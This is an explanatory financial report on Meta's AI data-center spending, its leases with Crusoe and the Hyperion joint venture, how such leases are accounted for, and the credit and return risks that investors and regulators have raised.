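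Meta's spending is already more than its business can comfortably fund. Its operations brought in $97 billion during the first nine months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Meta still had about $82 billion in cash and securities, and it plans to raise more through debt, partnerships and shares. The share sale could raise up to $95 billion, according to Deutscher's *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (2026).

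### The $600 billion commitment

Zuckerberg said at a White House dinner in September 2025 that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. In November 2025 Meta announced that it would commit more than $600 billion in the country by 2028 to cover AI technology, infrastructure and a larger workforce.

信報's *AI丨Meta與Crusoe簽約 獲1.6吉瓦AI算力*, a Chinese-language report on the Crusoe deals, says Meta promised at least $600 billion for AI infrastructure over the next several years. That omits the 2028 end date and treats the whole sum as infrastructure. Meta's wording also includes workforce spending and covers only the United States, so the Alberta data center would not count.

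How much Meta would have to spend in 2027 and 2028 to reach $600 billion depends on when the count starts. Suppose Meta meets the commitment through capital expenditure alone and spends about $70 billion in 2025 and $140 billion in 2026. If all of 2025 counts, it would need to spend another $390 billion over the following two years, or $195 billion a year. If the count begins in 2026, it would need to spend another $460 billion, or $230 billion a year.

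The $600 billion could include wages and other US costs, and some of Meta's capital expenditure goes to other countries, so these sums are not forecasts of its capital expenditure. They mainly show why it matters whether a report describes the commitment as infrastructure spending or as broader investment in Meta's US business.

The $600 billion commitment is also separate from Meta's contractual obligations and does not limit its spending. At the end of September, Meta had about $810 billion in leases that had not begun and other binding contracts, based on figures reported by 金融界. Many of those payments fall after 2028, and some may be for sites abroad.

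Payments to Crusoe could count toward the commitment because both sites are in the United States, but the payments would probably make up a small part of it. If the trackers' dates are right, Meta will have paid at most about a year's rent on most of the space by the end of 2028. Chips that Meta buys for the sites could add much more.

### What Meta needs the computing for

Zuckerberg told investors in July that a substantial amount of Meta's computing goes to training models. The rest supports Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, AI assistants and agents, and services for businesses. Meta did not say what percentage goes to each use.

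Training needs a lot of computing because Meta is building progressively larger models. Zuckerberg said Meta starts with smaller models, studies how they behave, and then scales up. In July, Meta's available models were still from early in that process. By October it had released Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) called its first frontier model, meaning one intended to compete with the most capable systems. Meta plans to build larger models, which would need more training capacity.

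Recommendations and advertising are less visible uses of AI, but they run constantly for 3.6 billion daily users. A language model identifies the subject and tone of every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram so that other systems can select who sees it. Meta has also introduced an advertising system that processes the content of ads and a person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately.

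Meta credits several improvements to its advertising models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks and a 15.7% increase in conversions on Facebook. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. These results give Meta a commercial reason to use more computing even if its newer AI products sell poorly. They don't show how much extra computing the improvements required, or whether another gigawatt would bring similar gains.

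Assistants and agents could add considerably more demand. Meta said in July that daily users of its Meta AI assistant had risen 60% since it rebuilt the product. More than a million businesses were using Meta's agents each week to answer customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg also described future personal agents that would work around the clock on a person's health, finances or other goals. Such agents would probably use more computing than an assistant that answers an occasional question, although smaller, more efficient models could handle many of the tasks.

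Meta sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies use them in their own software. It is also developing coding and productivity tools, and may sell some computing directly.

Li said Meta expected to remain short of computing for the foreseeable future, and that even its established businesses could profitably use more. That is management's judgment of future returns, made while it was asking investors to accept very high spending. But Meta's continued contracts with outside suppliers are at least consistent with a shortage.

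Neither Meta nor Crusoe has disclosed which of these uses the Texas and Missouri sites will serve. Childress could suit training because it would put about 1 GW on one campus, and large training runs benefit from fast connections among many accelerators. Inference is easier to spread across locations, as CoreWeave is doing for Meta. But Meta can also use a large campus for inference, and it told investors in October that it could shift computing among its core business, new products and model training. The first machines at Childress may therefore do different work from what Meta intended when it signed the contract.

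## Why does Meta lease capacity as well as build it?

Leasing lets Meta use land and grid connections that other companies have secured, and it spreads the cost of the buildings over many years. In return, Meta pays the developer's profit and commits to long-term rent. The Crusoe contracts are likely building leases, though this is unconfirmed. If so, they probably follow the build-to-suit model that Crusoe used at Abilene.

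### How a build-to-suit lease works

The developer finds land and applies for power, usually at its own expense. It designs the data center around one customer's needs, and the customer signs a lease before or early in construction. The developer then borrows most of the construction cost. Once the building is ready, the customer starts paying rent, which repays the lenders and leaves the developer a profit. The developer may also run the power and cooling systems throughout the lease.

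Several companies can share this work, as Lancium and Crusoe do at Childress. Investment funds often own part of the building too, as Blue Owl's do at Abilene.

A signed lease matters so much to lenders because a data center this large has few possible users. Once Meta has signed, a lender can judge whether Meta will pay its rent for the next 15 or 20 years, which is much easier than judging whether Crusoe will find a tenant. The lender normally takes a claim on both the rent and the building.

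Abilene gives an idea of how much a developer can borrow this way. The joint venture for the first two buildings was worth $3.4 billion, and CommercialSearch reported that the venture obtained $2.3 billion in financing. If that was all debt for those two buildings, lenders supplied about two-thirds of the money. They still took on construction risk, because a tenant usually owes no rent until the developer delivers. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) describes customer commitments, access to power and new kinds of financing as changing the industry's economics.

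### What Meta gains and what it gives up

Power is probably the main attraction of leasing, since Lancium already has approval for its grid connection at Childress. Meta can secure power for itself, as it has for its Louisiana campus, but that campus depends on new power plants.

Leasing also lowers Meta's upfront spending. Crusoe and its backers would raise the estimated $20 billion to $23 billion for buildings and power, which is about 15% of Meta's expected capital expenditure for 2026. Meta would still have to buy the chips.

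Leasing also shifts part of the construction risk to Crusoe. If the rent is fixed and transformers cost more than planned, the extra cost comes out of Crusoe's profit. But if a building is late, Meta still loses months of computing, which could hurt it more than a higher rent while it is short of capacity.

But leasing also means paying the developer a margin, as The Next Web pointed out. It can also raise financing costs, because the rent has to cover the project's interest and Meta can usually borrow more cheaply than a project such as Childress. On $20 billion of buildings, each extra percentage point of financing cost adds $200 million a year.

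Meta can also end up paying for a building it no longer needs. The data-center leases Meta signed in July 2026 run for 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Crusoe's tax agreement at Warrenton assumes new equipment every six years, so a lease of that length would cover at least three generations of chips. Nobody knows how much power and cooling the last generation will need, or whether Meta will want those chips in Missouri.

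Meta would depend on Crusoe to finish the buildings and keep them running, which is a risk given the outages at Abilene. A signed lease would also make Crusoe harder to replace than it was in Wyoming.

### Is leasing actually faster?

Construction schedules only modestly support the claim that developers build faster than Meta does. The best comparison is Meta's 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana. Meta broke ground there in February 2026 and expects to open it at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026).

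| Site | Builder | Construction began | First opening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana | Meta | February 2026 | End of 2027 or early 2028, planned | 22–25 months |
| El Paso, Texas | Meta | October 2025 | 2028, planned | 27–38 months |
| Childress, first building | Crusoe | July 2026 | February 2028, tracker's target | 19 months |
| Abilene, first two buildings | Crusoe | June 2024 | Within a year, achieved | 12 months or less |

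Childress is ahead of Lebanon by three to six months, but both dates are forecasts that could easily slip by that much. The two Abilene buildings were much quicker, and they are the only completed project in the table. But they total just 206 MW, and two years after breaking ground, Crusoe was still working on the other six buildings there.

Leasing probably saves Meta more time before construction than during it. Meta's July leases begin in 2027 and 2028, so the earliest could start within six months of signing. Buying land, obtaining power and building a large data center takes longer than that, so the first buildings must have been well under way when Meta signed.

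Leasing also lets Meta add capacity while its own construction teams are busy elsewhere. Meta is developing five large campuses, and Crusoe can work on Childress and Warrenton at the same time. This advantage is limited because developers compete with Meta for the same electricians and transformers.

### How a lease appears in the accounts

Under US accounting rules, a lease begins when the landlord makes the property available to the tenant. Before that date, the tenant normally discloses the commitment in a note to its accounts but puts no lease liability on its balance sheet. (A tenant that controls the building during construction is an exception, and has to record it as an asset while the work goes on.)

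An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose Meta signs a 15-year lease in 2026 that begins on January 1, 2028, with rent of $100 million due at the end of each year. The payments total $1.5 billion. To put the lease on its balance sheet, Meta has to convert those future payments into today's money. At an interest rate of 5%, they are worth:

$100 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 = $1.04 billion

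| Date (invented example) | Leases not yet begun, in the notes | Lease liability on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | $1.5 billion | None |
| End of 2027 | $1.5 billion | None |
| January 1, 2028 | None | $1.04 billion |
| End of 2028, after the first payment | None | $0.99 billion |

Meta would also record an asset of about $1.04 billion on January 1, 2028, for its right to use the building.

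The yearly cost depends on the type of lease. An operating lease, which is closer to ordinary renting, would cost Meta $100 million every year. With a finance lease, which is closer to a purchase on credit, Meta would instead record interest and depreciation of about $121 million in the first year and less later. The total over 15 years would be the same for both.

The choice also affects capital expenditure, which investors watch closely. Meta includes principal repayments on finance leases in that figure, and they would add $48 million in the first year of this example. An operating lease would add nothing. If Meta had built the data center itself, it might have reported about $1 billion of capital expenditure before the building opened.

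### Meta's leases that have not begun

At the end of 2025, Meta had $26.3 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet and another $103.77 billion in leases that had not begun. The total for leases yet to begin has since more than tripled to $355.7 billion, according to 张's *Meta未来支出承诺飙至8250亿美元，信用风险指标创历史新高*, which cites Meta's latest quarterly filing.

| Date | Leases not yet begun | Increase over the quarter |
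|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $103.77 billion | |
| March 31, 2026 | $182.88 billion | $79.1 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $278.99 billion | $96.1 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $355.7 billion | $76.7 billion |

The $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July account for most of the third-quarter increase. Meta may have signed more than the table shows, because a lease drops out of the total once it begins.

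These leases start at various dates up to 2036. In the first-quarter accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* gave their lengths as just over one year to 30 years. If the average is 18 years, $355.7 billion comes to about $20 billion a year in rent once all the leases have begun. Meta's operations generated cash at an annual rate of about $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so this rent would take roughly 15% of it.

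Meta's other binding contracts bring its total commitments to about $810 billion, but 张 and others reported $825 billion. The difference closely matches a separate promise to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity, which is almost certainly the Nebius guarantee.

Other large technology companies have made similar commitments. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (March 2026) put the largest cloud companies' future data-center leases above $700 billion. By November, according to Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026), the total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle was about $1.3 trillion, with Meta accounting for more than a quarter.

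### Hyperion's joint venture

Meta arranged outside money for Hyperion while keeping charge of construction. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. The venture was to pay for $27 billion of buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

Most of the money came from bonds, and Meta's share of the construction funding was almost $6 billion. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own AA-, but they paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt. That extra interest is part of the price of raising the money through a separate company.

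Meta rents the campus from the venture. The initial lease lasts four years, although Meta can extend it. Four years of rent would not repay the bondholders, so Meta gave them a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up the difference, up to a cap. Hypothetically, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion, unless the cap was lower.

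Meta therefore has more freedom to leave Hyperion than under an 18-year lease, but leaving could be expensive. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing fell, and then the campus would probably lose much of its value too.

The short lease also keeps the recorded liability small. Under US accounting rules, such a guarantee adds to the lease liability only the amount the tenant will probably have to pay. In Longport's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Meta's managers acknowledged that the venture would affect how the company reports capital expenditure and presented it as a way to get flexible, long-term capacity.

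There is no publicly known guarantee to Crusoe's investors. They might not need one with a lease of 15 or 20 years, because the rent alone could repay most of the debt. The $27 billion covers only part of Hyperion's current budget.

### Is the spending paying off?

Investors have doubted Meta's plans since at least October 2025, when the shares fell after Zuckerberg told them that spending would rise sharply in 2026. He defended the increase by saying Meta wanted to be sure it was "not underinvesting," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

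The doubts remained a year later. Before the third-quarter results, S&P Global analyst Melissa Otto wrote that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would produce returns for shareholders, Gerut reported. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said the market was questioning whether AI was producing the returns it had originally expected, according to KSL's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*, a Reuters story.

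Zuckerberg replied in October 2026 that "our investments are paying off." Revenue growth partly supports this. Third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, which is very fast growth for a company of this size. But Meta's costs rose 68%. About $9.9 billion of those costs came from a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without it, costs would have grown about 36%, still faster than revenue, and the operating margin would have fallen from 40% to 35%.

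It is hard to tell how much of Meta's revenue comes from AI. Meta says that better advertising models have increased clicks and purchases, but those gains appear in its ordinary advertising revenue, which also grows for other reasons. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that online commerce was the largest source of growth in the third quarter, but retailers may have spent more because Meta's AI found them more buyers or because they had more to sell. *Meta прагне перетворити надлишкові потужності штучного інтелекту на гроші* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, as of July, Meta did not publish revenue for its Meta AI assistant or its Llama models.

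Meta's best evidence for a new AI business is Muse, its personal AI agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is a strong start, but accounts don't necessarily produce revenue. According to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta planned to make Muse ten times more efficient in its use of computing within a year and expected it to be highly profitable within several years.

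Such an improvement would cut the cost of each task by about 90%. It could also leave Meta with more computing than it needs, unless people used Muse much more or Meta found other work for the machines. Meta would owe rent on its leased buildings whether or not it needed them.

### Borrowing costs and the Bank of England's warning

Lenders have become more cautious about Meta, though they still consider it a safe borrower. Investors can insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap. On October 22, 2026, the price of these swaps on Meta's debt reached a record of about 115 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to KSL. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt for five years costs about $115,000 a year. 张, using a different data provider, reported a peak of 119 basis points that day.

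KSL linked the rise to Meta's AI spending plans, but a New Mexico judge had also imposed a $25 billion privacy penalty on Meta the day before. Meta plans to appeal, but the penalty is more than ten times its negative free cash flow for the quarter and probably worried some lenders too.

On October 30, S&P kept Meta's rating at AA-, its fourth-highest grade, but changed the outlook to negative, which means a downgrade is possible. EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026) attributed the change to strained cash flow and uncertain returns from AI.

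Meta may have to borrow much more. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that a shareholder filing described a possible need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Leasing reduces how much Meta itself has to raise, but the developers and their investors must provide the money instead. The developers' lenders rely on Meta's rent for repayment, so doubts about Meta's credit could also increase Crusoe's borrowing costs.

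S&P's global head of digital infrastructure told the Financial Times that there was no completely clear picture of the companies' liabilities, according to 凤凰网's *Meta季度自由现金流自2012年来首次转负，AI资本开支与债务风险受关注* (2026). Some of those liabilities are in leases, private loans, separate financing companies and guarantees. Meta's total for leases that have not begun is one of the easier parts to see because it is public.

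In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to global financial risks, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread.

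Data-center leases can make investments in different borrowers depend on the same company. An insurance company might own Meta's bonds, Hyperion's bonds and part of a loan to a developer like Crusoe, all of which depend on Meta continuing to pay for computing. Meta is unlikely to stop paying rent while its advertising business is this profitable. Developers that have borrowed for sites without a tenant are more exposed, because they would suffer as soon as Meta and its rivals stopped signing new leases.

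### Could Meta sell computing it doesn't need?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent spare machines to their cloud customers. Meta has no comparable business, so it bears more of the risk of building or leasing too much, as 张 noted.

On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business to sell its excess computing power. The plans could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10%, while CoreWeave's fell 10.8% and Nebius's 12.4%. Investors apparently expected Meta to buy less from those two suppliers and to compete with them for other customers.

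Zuckerberg confirmed about a week later that Meta was exploring the idea and said it "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). But he gave no clear answer when investors asked about it on the October earnings call, 张 reported. As of early December, Meta has not announced a launch date, prices or customers.

Сизов reported that SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in May to sell Anthropic all the computing capacity at its Colossus 1 data center, and later made similar deals with Google and Reflection AI. That precedent shows that a company can find buyers for capacity it built for its own models, at least while computing is scarce.

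Meta says it is short of computing too, but it could still have some to sell if capacity arrives in large blocks. A new campus might give Meta more than it needs for several months, and it could rent out the surplus until its own models and products could use it.

Selling spare computing capacity would help Meta much less in a long slump. If demand for AI fell short of expectations and left Meta with too much capacity, Microsoft, Google and the neoclouds would probably have too much as well, and prices would fall. Meta might then earn less from a leased building than it paid in rent.
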